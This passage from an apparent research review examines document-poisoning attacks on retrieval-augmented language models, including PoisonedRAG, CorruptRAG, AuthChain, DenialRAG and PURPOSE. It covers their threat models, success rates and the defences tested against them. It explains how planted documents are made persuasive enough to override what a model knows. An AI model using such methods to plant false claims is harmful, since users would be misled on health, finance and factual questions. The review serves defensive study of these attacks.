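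A model can also weigh the two answers in its own reasoning. This worked better than the confidence rule for GPT-4o, on average across six question sets, but worse for Llama 3 8B. In one case, a false document claimed that Richard Daley had been mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years. Llama recalled that he was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, which was enough to answer the question, but chose Philadelphia because the document gave specific details.

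Huang and colleagues improved Llama's reasoning with a form of DPO that preferred reasoning leading to the document's answer or the model's own, whichever was right. Bi and colleagues had always preferred the document's answer in training. On TriviaQA, Llama's accuracy with false documents rose from 34.0 to 61.0 per cent, while its accuracy with true ones fell only slightly, from 86.7 to 85.3 per cent. Later systems also give the model explicit signals about conflicts. For one such system, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing through the Conflict* a drop of 29.3 percentage points in cases where a misleading document overrode the model's knowledge.

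GPT-4o could judge its own knowledge to some extent but was worse at recognising a bad document. It averaged 74.3 per cent when it relied on confidence in its own answer and 62.1 per cent when it relied on confidence in the document-based answer. A model's confidence in its own answer can't help when it has no relevant knowledge. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested a defence that discards suspicious documents. On questions about fictional events, the defence reduced accuracy from 29.1 to 5.8 per cent even without an attack.

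Newer models can also take their own memory into account, at least when the prompt tells them to. In Jeripity Venkata's test of that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still followed the false sentence for 11.8 per cent of obscure subjects but for none of the well-known ones. Jeripity Venkata suggests operators could tell models to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge, but he notes that nobody has tested how well this works against an attacker.

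### Different rules for different tasks

Whether a model should follow a document also depends on what the user wants. If the user asks for a summary of the false page about the World Cup final, the summary should report that, according to the page, Brazil won. Naming Spain as the winner without comment would misrepresent the page. If the user instead asks who holds the World Cup, the right answer is Spain, even with the same page in the model's context.

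Context-aware decoding suits the first task well. Shi and colleagues asked a model to summarise an obituary of an actor named Lally that gave neither his age nor any link to Westminster. With ordinary decoding, the model called him a "Westminister actor" who had died aged 82. With context-aware decoding, it mentioned only facts from the article. The method makes a model rely more on the text it is given, which helps keep invented details out of a summary but would also make a question-answering system more likely to repeat a planted claim.

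Sun and colleagues built five tasks around the same facts to test this dependence:

| Task | Right response when a passage contradicts the model's memory |
|---|---|
| Extract a sentence | Copy the sentence |
| Answer from the passage | Give the passage's answer |
| Answer from own knowledge | Give the remembered answer |
| Combine knowledge and passage | Give both answers |
| Answer from two retrieved passages that disagree | Give both answers and explain the conflict |

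Conflict hardly affected extraction but reduced performance on the other tasks. When the instructions told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its memory. The same model often followed plausible false passages when told to ignore them. Making it more or less faithful to the passage would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. Sun and colleagues saw this trade-off when they repeated the passage in the prompt or asked for a rationale. Models relied more on the passage, which helped when the passage was the right source and hurt when memory was.

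Turning structured data into sentences resembles extraction, and false input does little harm to faithfulness in this task. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that counterfactual data lowered faithfulness by only 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge was a language model, and a second judge measured a drop of 0.177. Sun and colleagues warn that a judge model's own memory can bias its grades when the text contradicts that memory.

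Reporting both the passage's answer and the model's own is often the most useful response to a factual question, but training for faithfulness can discourage it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 often gave both. Their reward rule penalises any response that contains the true answer, even if it also reports the passage's claim. A model trained this way learns to leave out the information that would alert a user to the conflict.

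## How a poisoned document reaches the model

Before a false document can mislead a model, someone has to get it into the store and the retriever has to select it. In most poisoning studies, researchers skip the first step by adding the documents to a test store themselves. They then measure how often the retriever selects the documents and how often the model repeats the documents' claims.

### Who can add documents, and what they know

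A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In PoisonedRAG, the attack Zou and colleagues published in 2024, the attacker chooses one or more target questions and a false target answer for each. For the World Cup question, the target answer might be "Brazil". An attacker could also spread false medical advice, promote a brand to people who ask for product recommendations, or make a financially sound company look close to bankruptcy.

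Who can add a document depends on the store. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or publish a web page, while a company's private files are open mainly to insiders. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents, but they didn't test whether moderators would remove the false text. In a small simulated review in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), reviewers rated 78 per cent of the poisoned passages from Qian's own attack as likely to survive. Qian warns that these ratings reflect how plausible the passages look and don't show whether an attacker could get them into a real store.

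Zou and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't read the store or query the model. In their black-box setting, the attacker can't access the retriever either. In their white-box setting, the attacker knows the retriever's weights, which is realistic when a system uses a publicly available retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. Both settings assume that the attacker knows how the user will word the question. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) varies this knowledge and measures retrieval separately from what the model does with the documents.

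### Two conditions for success

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a poisoned document must meet. It must be among the top-k documents retrieved for the target question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the target answer when it is the only document provided (the generation condition). They reason that a document that leads the model to the target answer on its own is more likely to do so alongside others.

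Both conditions follow from the attacker's objective, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

ASR = (1/*M*) Σ 1[ LLM(*q*ᵢ, E(*q*ᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = *r*ᵢ ]

Here *M* is the number of target questions, *q*ᵢ is one of them and *r*ᵢ is its target answer. D is the original store. The attacker controls only Γ, the set of poisoned documents, which contains a fixed number *N* for each question. E(*q*ᵢ, D ∪ Γ) is the set of *k* documents that the retriever returns from the combined store. The bracket is 1 if the model's answer matches the target and 0 otherwise, so the average is the attack success rate (ASR).

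When there is one poisoned document per question, the rate splits into two factors:

ASR = P(retrieved) × P(accepted | retrieved)

Suppose the retriever returns the poisoned document for 90 of 100 target questions, and the model gives the target answer in 60 per cent of those cases. The attack success rate is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent. A more persuasive document could raise it to 90 per cent at most, and a defence that halves either rate would cut it to 27 per cent. Multiplying the rates assumes that the model never gives the target answer by chance, which is roughly true when the answer is an arbitrary falsehood.

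Earlier attacks tended to meet only one of the two conditions, getting a text retrieved and making the model give the target answer. In 2023, Zhong and others showed that strings of meaningless text could enter the search results for a wide range of questions. When Zou and colleagues tested this attack on Natural Questions, its texts made up 99 per cent of the retrieved results, but the model gave the target answer only 1 per cent of the time. They also adapted an attack designed to control a model's output. The retriever never selected its texts, and the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time.

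Researchers also have to decide what counts as giving the target answer. Zou and colleagues counted any response that contained it. When they read the responses themselves, their judgments mostly agreed with this rule, but the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 92 per cent. In one response that the rule counted as a success, GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) counts a response only if it contains the target answer and does not contain the correct one. This stricter rule excludes responses that report both answers and leave the user to judge.

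### The PoisonedRAG results

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents) and MS-MARCO (questions put to the Bing search engine). The first two use stores built from Wikipedia, and the third uses web pages. For each target question they added five poisoned documents, and the retriever then returned the top five from the whole store. Eight models answered the questions, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The table gives the black-box results:

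| Question set | Documents in the original store | Share of top-five places held by poisoned documents | Attack success, range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 89–96% |

The most quoted attack success rate, 97 per cent on Natural Questions, is for PaLM 2. GPT-4 and the smallest Llama 2 model had the same rate. Knowing the retriever's weights made little difference. In this white-box setting, poisoned documents took all of the top five search results on Natural Questions, but PaLM 2's rate stayed at 97 per cent.

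The poisoned documents hardly affected other questions. In the black-box setting, the system retrieved a poisoned document for only 0.3 per cent of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checked the system's average accuracy would therefore be unlikely to notice the attack.

More elaborate systems were less vulnerable, but attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Zou and colleagues tested Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess retrieved documents before relying on them, and the black-box attack succeeded 73 to 87 per cent of the time. Both designs mainly check relevance, and a poisoned document is relevant to its target question. An agent that ran its own searches over several steps gave the attacker's target answer 72 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, 58 per cent on HotpotQA and 52 per cent on MS-MARCO.

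### What the 97 per cent presupposes

Five poisoned documents are a tiny share of 2.7 million, but the model receives only five retrieved documents, and on Natural Questions an average of 4.8 of those were poisoned. The headline figure therefore mainly shows what a model does when nearly all its evidence supports the same false answer.

To see what happened when poisoned documents were a minority, Zou and colleagues fixed how many of the five retrieved documents were poisoned:

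| Poisoned documents among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single poisoned document succeeded about half the time against four clean ones, but a clean document doesn't necessarily contain the right answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to check the top five documents for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions, in a store without any poisoning. For most questions, fewer than three of the five were relevant. A lone poisoned document may therefore face only one or two documents that contradict it, and sometimes none, so its success rate may overstate how strongly models prefer the false document.

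Zou and colleagues randomly drew 100 closed questions, which have one specific factual answer, from each question set. GPT-4 generated a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers checked by hand that it differed from the right one. Random selection guards against picking easy targets, but closed questions leave out requests for advice or explanation, where success is harder to define. A set of 100 questions is also too small for differences of a few percentage points between models to mean much.

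The test included questions that the system got wrong even without an attack. Before the attack, it answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80 per cent on HotpotQA and 83 per cent on MS-MARCO. Some of the 97 successful attacks on Natural Questions therefore replaced one wrong answer with another. Even so, if 70 of the 100 answers were right before the attack and 97 were the attacker's afterwards, at least 67 must have changed from right to wrong. The test also didn't measure how many of these facts the model knew from memory, which later studies checked before attacking.

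Zou and colleagues found two reasons why the attack sometimes failed. In some cases, a clean document with the right answer was among the top five retrieved. In others, the poisoned document itself mentioned the right answer, and the model gave that answer. They link this to the parametric bias that Kortukov and colleagues described, which helped here because the model remembered the right answer.

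### The defences that Zou and colleagues tried

Zou and colleagues tested four simple defences. The first reworded the user's question before retrieval, so that it no longer matched the wording the attacker expected. This lowered the black-box attack's success rate from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions, from 99 to 93 per cent on HotpotQA and from 91 to 79 per cent on MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA, poisoned documents still filled all of the top five places. The attack therefore doesn't depend heavily on knowing the exact question, because a retriever built to match meanings will also match a rewording.

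The second defence flagged documents with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. This method detects garbled writing, but the scores of poisoned and clean documents overlapped so much that catching most of the poisoned ones would also have removed many clean ones. The third defence deleted exact duplicates, which had no effect on the attack's success rate because the five poisoned documents for each question differed.

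The fourth defence was to retrieve more documents than the attacker had planted. With 50 documents in the prompt, at most five were poisoned, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41 per cent. This was the largest reduction of the four, but the model has to process ten times as much text for each question, and an attacker can respond by planting more documents.

### One document can be enough

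Planting five documents for each question takes more effort than planting one and gives moderators more to find. Two attacks published in 2025 were designed to work with one. The first, CorruptRAG, greatly improved on PoisonedRAG, which succeeded about half the time with one document among five. Given that success rate, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who developed CorruptRAG, overstate the case when they argue that PoisonedRAG works only when its documents outnumber those with the correct answer.

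Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran both attacks with one poisoned document per question and five documents retrieved. They used four GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and two versions of CorruptRAG:

| Question set | PoisonedRAG, black-box, one document | CorruptRAG, one document |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52–69% | 85–97% |
| HotpotQA | 60–83% | 84–98% |
| MS-MARCO | 55–69% | 85–96% |

The gap arose because the models were more likely to accept CorruptRAG's claim over the other documents. The retriever selected the two attacks' documents about equally often on Natural Questions, at 99 per cent of the time for PoisonedRAG and 98 per cent for CorruptRAG. CorruptRAG's success rate also stayed about the same when the number of retrieved documents rose from five to 30, whereas PoisonedRAG had weakened as clean documents were added.

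Unlike PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer to the target question. Zhang and colleagues say that an attacker could get it by asking the system the question beforehand. This seems to conflict with their assumption that the attacker can't query the model directly, but if the answer is a public fact, the attacker could look it up. The requirement matters more for a private store, where the answer may not be available elsewhere.

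A stronger version of the defence retrieves more documents. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of one-document PoisonedRAG from 69 to 14 per cent, but lowered CorruptRAG's only from 97 to 80 per cent. (The paper's text gives the reduced rate for PoisonedRAG as 1 per cent, but its results table gives 14.) A defence that works by outnumbering false documents may therefore fail against an unusually persuasive one.

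The second attack, AuthChain, comes from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), which tested it on the same 100 questions per dataset that Zou and colleagues had used. Its average success rate across six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, was 87.0 per cent on HotpotQA, 81.5 per cent on MS-MARCO and 77.8 per cent on Natural Questions.

The study reports retrieval and success separately, so the two factors can be worked out for each attack. The following figures are for GPT-4o on MS-MARCO, with one poisoned document per question:

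| Attack | Retrieved | Attack success | Accepted when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 93% | 25% | 25 / 93 = 27% |
| AuthChain | 91% | 84% | 84 / 91 = 92% |

The retriever selected AuthChain's document slightly less often than the other attack's, yet AuthChain succeeded more than three times as often. The retriever selected both attacks' documents nearly every time, so almost all the improvement came from the model accepting AuthChain's document more often. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that models accept coherent passages more often than crudely altered ones.

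*One Shot Dominance* also tested how well false documents persuade models when true documents contradict them. It used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents. For each question, it made two kinds of false document, one by changing the answer in a true document and the other by strengthening that altered document with part of the AuthChain method. The models then read one of these alongside a growing share of true documents. When half the documents were true, GPT-4o gave the false answer 17.9 per cent of the time with the plain alteration and 55.5 per cent with the strengthened version. When three-quarters were true, the rates were 2.5 and 46.1 per cent, so a majority of true documents protected GPT-4o much less against the strengthened version.

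AuthChain succeeded less often when three rounds of related dialogue came before the target question. Its success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 90 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA and from 74 to between 54 and 57 per cent on the other two question sets. The study suggests that the added dialogue may support the correct answer. Rewording the question made little difference. Two published defence frameworks, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, reduced the success rate to between 11 and 60 per cent, depending on the model and question set. The study covers only factual questions and public knowledge sources, so it does not show how well the attack would work on a store whose operators verify each document.

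Four research groups have measured how often PoisonedRAG succeeds on Natural Questions with a single poisoned document. Zou and colleagues found a success rate of 48 per cent with one among five documents, Zhang and colleagues found 52 to 69 per cent, and *One Shot Dominance* reports 44 to 67 per cent. Qian found 48.2 per cent with Llama 2 7B and a smaller document store, counting only responses that GPT-4 judged to endorse the false answer. The models and scoring rules differ, so the agreement is partly luck, but half to two-thirds is a better estimate of the success rate with one such document than 97 per cent.

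### How the size of the store matters

A larger store contains more clean documents that can compete with a poisoned one for the top places. Qian tested this with a different attack in 2026, adding one poisoned document for each of 3,452 questions to stores of increasing size:

| Passages in the store | Poisoned document in the top ten | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
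| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

When the store grew 210-fold, the attack's success rate fell by about a third. It fell faster than the rate at which the retriever selected poisoned documents. Qian attributes this to better clean documents, which weaken a poisoned document's influence even when it is retrieved. Another possible reason is that the retrieval figures cover the top ten places, but the model read only five documents in the main tests. In a larger store, more poisoned documents may have slipped into places six to ten, where they count as retrieved but the model doesn't read them.

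The downward trend is more reliable than the rates. In a control test, Qian used retrieved documents without the false claim, and the judge still counted 21.3 per cent of the responses as successful attacks. If the judge over-counts by a similar amount at every size, the decline is real but the true rates are lower. Qian also used a sample of 1,500 questions for the three largest stores, and tested the effect of size only with Llama 2 7B. In RSB, a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences that Qian cites, larger stores also made attacks less effective.

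A larger document store can give little protection when an attacker plants several documents that closely match a question. Zou and colleagues repeated the PoisonedRAG attack in a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages and still achieved 95 per cent success on Natural Questions. They had planted five documents per question, and these still held 95 per cent of the top-five places. Extra passages help only if some of them rank above the poisoned documents, and few passages written for other purposes match a question as closely as one written to target it. A larger store offers more protection when the attacker has only one document or can't match the question so closely.

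Small test stores are a poor guide to this effect. *ToxicRAG* (2026) varied the size of a HotpotQA store from 1,000 to 100,000 documents, keeping the relevant documents for its 100 target questions and filling the rest at random. It states that this test measures sensitivity to size under controlled conditions, not performance on the full collection. A random document about another subject is unlikely to be retrieved for a target question, whereas a real store of millions may hold many documents about the question's subject.

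### The retriever, the model and the number of documents

Other design choices affect the two factors differently. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 combinations of settings on 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, then estimated each setting's average effect.

The choice of retriever had the largest effect on whether a poisoned document reached the model. BM25, an older method, ranks documents by the words they share with the question. Compared with BM25, a retriever that follows links between related documents reduced the chance of a poisoned document reaching the model by 17 percentage points, and one based on embedding vectors reduced it by 4 points. The poisoned documents in this test shared many words with the questions, so BM25 might do better against a different attack.

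The model had the largest effect on the attack success rate, which was 17 points higher with gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout, which declined to answer more often. Adding a second, clean copy of the store lowered the rate by 4 points because it supplied more competing evidence. Poisoning the second copy as well raised the rate by 6 points, which more than cancelled that reduction.

In tests by Pereira and colleagues, retrieving five documents instead of two made a poisoned document 9 percentage points more likely to reach the model, because the system then included poisoned documents ranked third, fourth or fifth. Zou and colleagues had found that retrieving more documents weakened their attack, because their poisoned documents already filled the top five places and any further documents were clean. Retrieving more documents can therefore either bring in a poisoned document or add clean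 documents alongside it, depending on where it ranks.

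## When a model knows the answer and accepts the false one

A model that doesn't know a fact has no knowledge to contradict a false document about it. Facts that the model does know are a harder test of an attack, but most poisoning studies, including Zou and colleagues' tests of PoisonedRAG, mix known and unknown facts. To measure how often a false document overrides what the model knows, researchers have to keep only the questions that the model answers correctly without documents.

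### Overriding a correct answer

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, ran this test on GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 questions from TruthfulQA. GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly from memory and Llama answered 49. Each model answered again with three passages in the prompt. The true passages came from a Wikipedia search whose query included the right answer, and Llama wrote the false ones. The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

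The parametric override rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly from memory but wrongly with the passages:

| False passages among the three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

(The Llama percentages fit 48 questions, not 49, so one question seems to have dropped out.)

Both models lost about four in ten of their correct answers even when none of the passages was meant to mislead. Three false passages raised that loss rate by only 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama, or 14 and 7 questions. Yigit-Sert suggests that the Wikipedia passages may have been noisy or incomplete, since a program selected them. The rate also counts every reply without the right answer, including those that give no answer, so it doesn't measure how often a model accepted the false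 claim.

The confidence ratings help separate these cases. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each wrong answer as 0 (hedged), 1 (neutral) or 2 (definite). The average score was higher with three false passages than with true ones, by 1.61 for GPT-4o and 1.59 for Llama. Because the scale ends at 2, wrong answers must have averaged at most about 0.4 with true passages and at least about 1.6 with false ones. The models therefore mostly hedged their wrong answers when the passages were true, perhaps because the passages didn't settle the question, but stated them firmly when the passages were false. Subtracting one override rate from the other probably understates the effect of the false passages, because it counts hedged and confident errors equally. The scores measure only how assertive the wording is, and they depend on one person's judgement.

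The effect of false passages varied by question. The model's answer for the number of neurons in the human brain was about 86 billion from memory, but 97 billion when two or three passages were false. On whether a pen or a sword is more useful in a physical fight, the answer remained the sword with two false passages but changed to the pen with three. No mixture of passages changed the answer that Harvard University is older than Newton's laws of motion.

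Accuracy differed significantly across the four conditions for both models, but the differences between one condition and the next are small. The "sharp break" that Yigit-Sert describes in Llama's results at two false passages was a difference of five questions. The overall level is easier to trust, because GPT-4o's rate with three false passages is close to the rate in *ClashEval*, where it gave up 61 per cent of its correct answers.

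### False health pages

Developers train models to resist medical misinformation, so false documents should have difficulty misleading them on health questions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on other health subjects. It didn't exclude questions that a model got wrong from memory, but GPT-4.1 answered 88.9 per cent of the non-COVID questions correctly without any document. If false documents reduce that accuracy to a few per cent, most of the model's errors must be on questions whose answers it knew.

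Some of the documents were real pages that human assessors had labelled as helpful or harmful. The rest were adversarial pages of six kinds, which an earlier project had generated with language models. The table shows how often two models gave the medically correct answer after reading one document of each type, when the user asked the question neutrally:

| Document | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
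|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page by a human author | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Paraphrase of a harmful page | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Helpful page with its facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| Page modelled on harmful pages about the same question | 6.1% | 6.5% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
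| False page written from scratch | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

The pages written from scratch did much more damage than misinformation that people had published. They also did more damage than altered pages, as Xie and colleagues' results would suggest. Paraphrasing a harmful page made it less damaging, possibly because the paraphrase read less naturally.

After reading a false page, all six models in the study answered COVID-19 questions more accurately than general health questions. The researchers suspect that training after the pandemic concentrated on COVID-19 and neglected less prominent subjects, such as whether duct tape removes warts. They didn't test this explanation, and the pages also came from different sources, with news sites used for COVID-19 and the wider web for general health.

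The user's own assumptions also affected the answers. One question was about whether the drug Dupixent treats eczema, which it does. In one version, the user mentioned a doctor's recommendation and asked how the drug works. In another, the user had heard the claim but didn't believe it. On general health questions, GPT-4.1 without documents was right 92.5 per cent of the time when the user's assumption was correct and 66.7 per cent when it was mistaken. A helpful page raised these figures to 97.4 and 93.0 per cent, narrowing the gap. With a false page written from scratch, accuracy was 1.7 per cent whether the user's assumption was correct or mistaken.

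The study reports that results were always best when the user's assumption was correct and worst when it was mistaken, but its tables contain exceptions. For example, GPT-5 with a helpful COVID-19 page was right 86.0 per cent of the time when the user's assumption was correct and 95.8 per cent when it was mistaken.

When GPT-4.1 read a false page written from scratch and the user's assumption was correct, adding a helpful page to the prompt raised its accuracy on general health from 1.7 per cent to 39.1 per cent with the helpful page first and 45.0 per cent with it second. The model was still about twice as accurate with no documents.

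Helpful excerpts fully protected the model only when they made up most of what it was given. With eight helpful excerpts and two false ones, GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly. With two helpful excerpts and eight false ones from pages written from scratch, it was right 4.35 per cent of the time. In another test, a ranking model chose the ten best excerpts from all the documents, and on average more than nine of them were adversarial. GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions was then 13.0 per cent for general health and 24.9 per cent for COVID-19. But the collection contained six adversarial documents for every helpful one, and more than three-quarters of it was adversarial before ranking. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often a real search would fail this way.

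A language model graded the answers in all these tests. Its labels agreed strongly with those of a second model, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 for COVID-19 and 0.82 for general health. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but even models that agree could still make the same mistakes.

### Whether stronger models resist better

Stronger models usually know more, which should help them reject false documents, but the health results only partly support this. GPT-5 resisted false COVID-19 pages better than GPT-4.1, but it was no better against the most damaging pages on general health.

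*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared eight models. Its attack uses a single passage that acknowledges the correct answer and rejects it. Earlier attacks had mostly left out the correct answer because mentioning it might prompt the model to recall it, a reasonable concern given the parametric bias that Kortukov and colleagues had found.

The researchers compared DenialRAG with other single-document attacks, including PoisonedRAG, which in this setting simply asserts the false answer, and CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as out of date. These are average success rates over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with 100 questions from each:

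| Model | PoisonedRAG | DenialRAG | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 90% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 69% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 40% | 79% |

In seven of the eight models, the passage that addressed the conflict succeeded more often than the bare assertion. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial from their passages, average success across four of the models fell by 17 percentage points. Adding clean passages barely helped. With 19 of them alongside the poisoned one, DenialRAG still succeeded 93 per cent of the time on Mistral-7B and 83 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B.

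GPT-5.5 was the only model on which DenialRAG did no better than the bare assertion. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that naming the correct answer lets a strong model check that answer against its memory. GPT-5.5 was still very vulnerable to CorruptRAG. Memory is a poor defence against a claim that the facts have changed, since a model can correctly remember that Argentina held the World Cup and still not know whether another country has won it since.

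Using a stronger model therefore seems to help against some falsehoods much more than others. Zhurekbay and colleagues classed the first four models in the table as cheaper and the last four as frontier models. DenialRAG's average success fell by 30 points from the first group to the second, whereas CorruptRAG's fell by only 12. Newer models weren't consistently safer, as all three attacks in the table worked better on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o.

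Two features of the test limit what it shows about memory. The researchers kept questions that the system answered correctly with clean documents, so some answers may have come from those documents rather than the model's memory. They also used the same loose scoring rule as Zou and colleagues, which counts any reply containing the false answer as a successful attack.

*PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem by using a language model to sort replies into those that support the correct answer, the false answer, both or neither. The model's labels matched human ones on 293 of 300 replies. Unlike DenialRAG, the attack in *PURPOSE* uses a passage that stays consistent with what the target model is likely to know and presents the false answer as a later development.

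They tested it on plain retrieval systems and on systems that try to resolve conflicts before answering. One of these is AstuteRAG, which has the model state what it remembers and compare this with the retrieved documents. The table gives the average share of replies that supported only the false answer, over the same three question sets:

| Model | Plain system: PoisonedRAG | Plain system: PURPOSE | AstuteRAG: PoisonedRAG | AstuteRAG: PURPOSE |
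|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 83% | 11% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 84% | 13% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 75% | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 42% | 57% | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 69% | 7% | 12% |

Making the model compare the documents with its memory nearly always defeated the bare assertion. Against PURPOSE, it worked well for GPT-5.2 but hardly at all for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.2, PURPOSE succeeded 69 per cent of the time without this comparison and 12 per cent with it, so the model evidently already had much of the relevant knowledge. How well a model resists therefore depends on whether it uses what it knows, as well as on how much it knows.

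A further test varied only the content of the attack's passage. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and AstuteRAG on Natural Questions, a passage that only asserted the false answer succeeded 12 per cent of the time, while the full version succeeded 58 per cent of the time.

An attack benefits less from avoiding contradictions when the system doesn't check for them. On plain systems with GPT-5.2, PARADOX, an older attack that openly contradicts known facts, succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for PURPOSE. Wang and colleagues didn't filter their questions by what the models knew. Without any attack, the plain systems answered 11 to 40 per cent of them incorrectly, so the success rates include some cases where there was no correct answer to override.

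### Repeating, believing and acting

All of these experiments record what a model writes, so they show that it repeated a false claim, sometimes moments after giving the correct answer. They don't show that it believed the claim, if believing means treating it as true in other circumstances, such as when someone asks about its consequences or repeats the question without the document. A model can also repeat a claim while retaining the fact that contradicts it, as Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently did in Jeripity Venkata's tests.

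Accepting a claim is also different from acting on it. A model may pay an invoice that it has just described as suspicious because the user asked it to, or it may accept a claim and have no reason to act on it. A reader can check a wrong answer before relying on it, but a payment takes effect as soon as the model makes it. Two studies from 2026 suggest that models often don't become more cautious when they notice something wrong with their evidence.

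### Noticing a conflict and still giving bad advice

For *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) wrote six four-turn conversations on health, technical safety, finance and the environment. At every turn, the system retrieved five more documents, some misleading, and kept the earlier ones in the prompt. In the third turn, the user asked the model to reconcile the evidence, and in the fourth, to recommend an action. A program searched the third reply for words that signal a contradiction, and a small language model judged whether the final advice was dangerous.

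| Model | Noted a contradiction | Gave dangerous advice (automated judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 18% |

The model that noted contradictions most often also gave dangerous advice most often. Within each model, noting a contradiction raised or lowered the rate of dangerous advice by less than 10 percentage points. Yu and colleagues call this a gap between monitoring and control.

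Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages are unreliable, calling the study "a qualitative diagnosis, not a precise measurement". Their automated judges agreed only weakly with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.12 for the judge that scored most of the results and 0.38 for the best one. On 194 replies checked by hand, the judges rated 32 to 55 per cent as dangerous and the humans 15 per cent. The judges often mistook a warning about a risk for dangerous advice. The word "however" alone accounted for 41 to 68 per cent of the apparent acknowledgements, and a model can write it without having detected anything wrong.

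They therefore had people label 450 pairs of replies. These annotators agreed much better (a kappa of 0.66 for safety), and the main result held. Across the four models, dangerous advice was between 2.2 points less common and 1.3 points more common after the model had acknowledged a contradiction. This is the study's best evidence for the gap, but it could have missed a modest protective effect because people considered so few replies dangerous.

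Prompts that encouraged caution raised the rate of acknowledgement in every model but didn't reliably make the advice safer. When the prompt allowed Qwen2.5-7B to express uncertainty, dangerous advice fell from 67 to 35 per cent by the automated count and from 15 to 8 per cent by the human one. In Llama 3 8B, the same prompt raised the automated count from 39 to 47 per cent.

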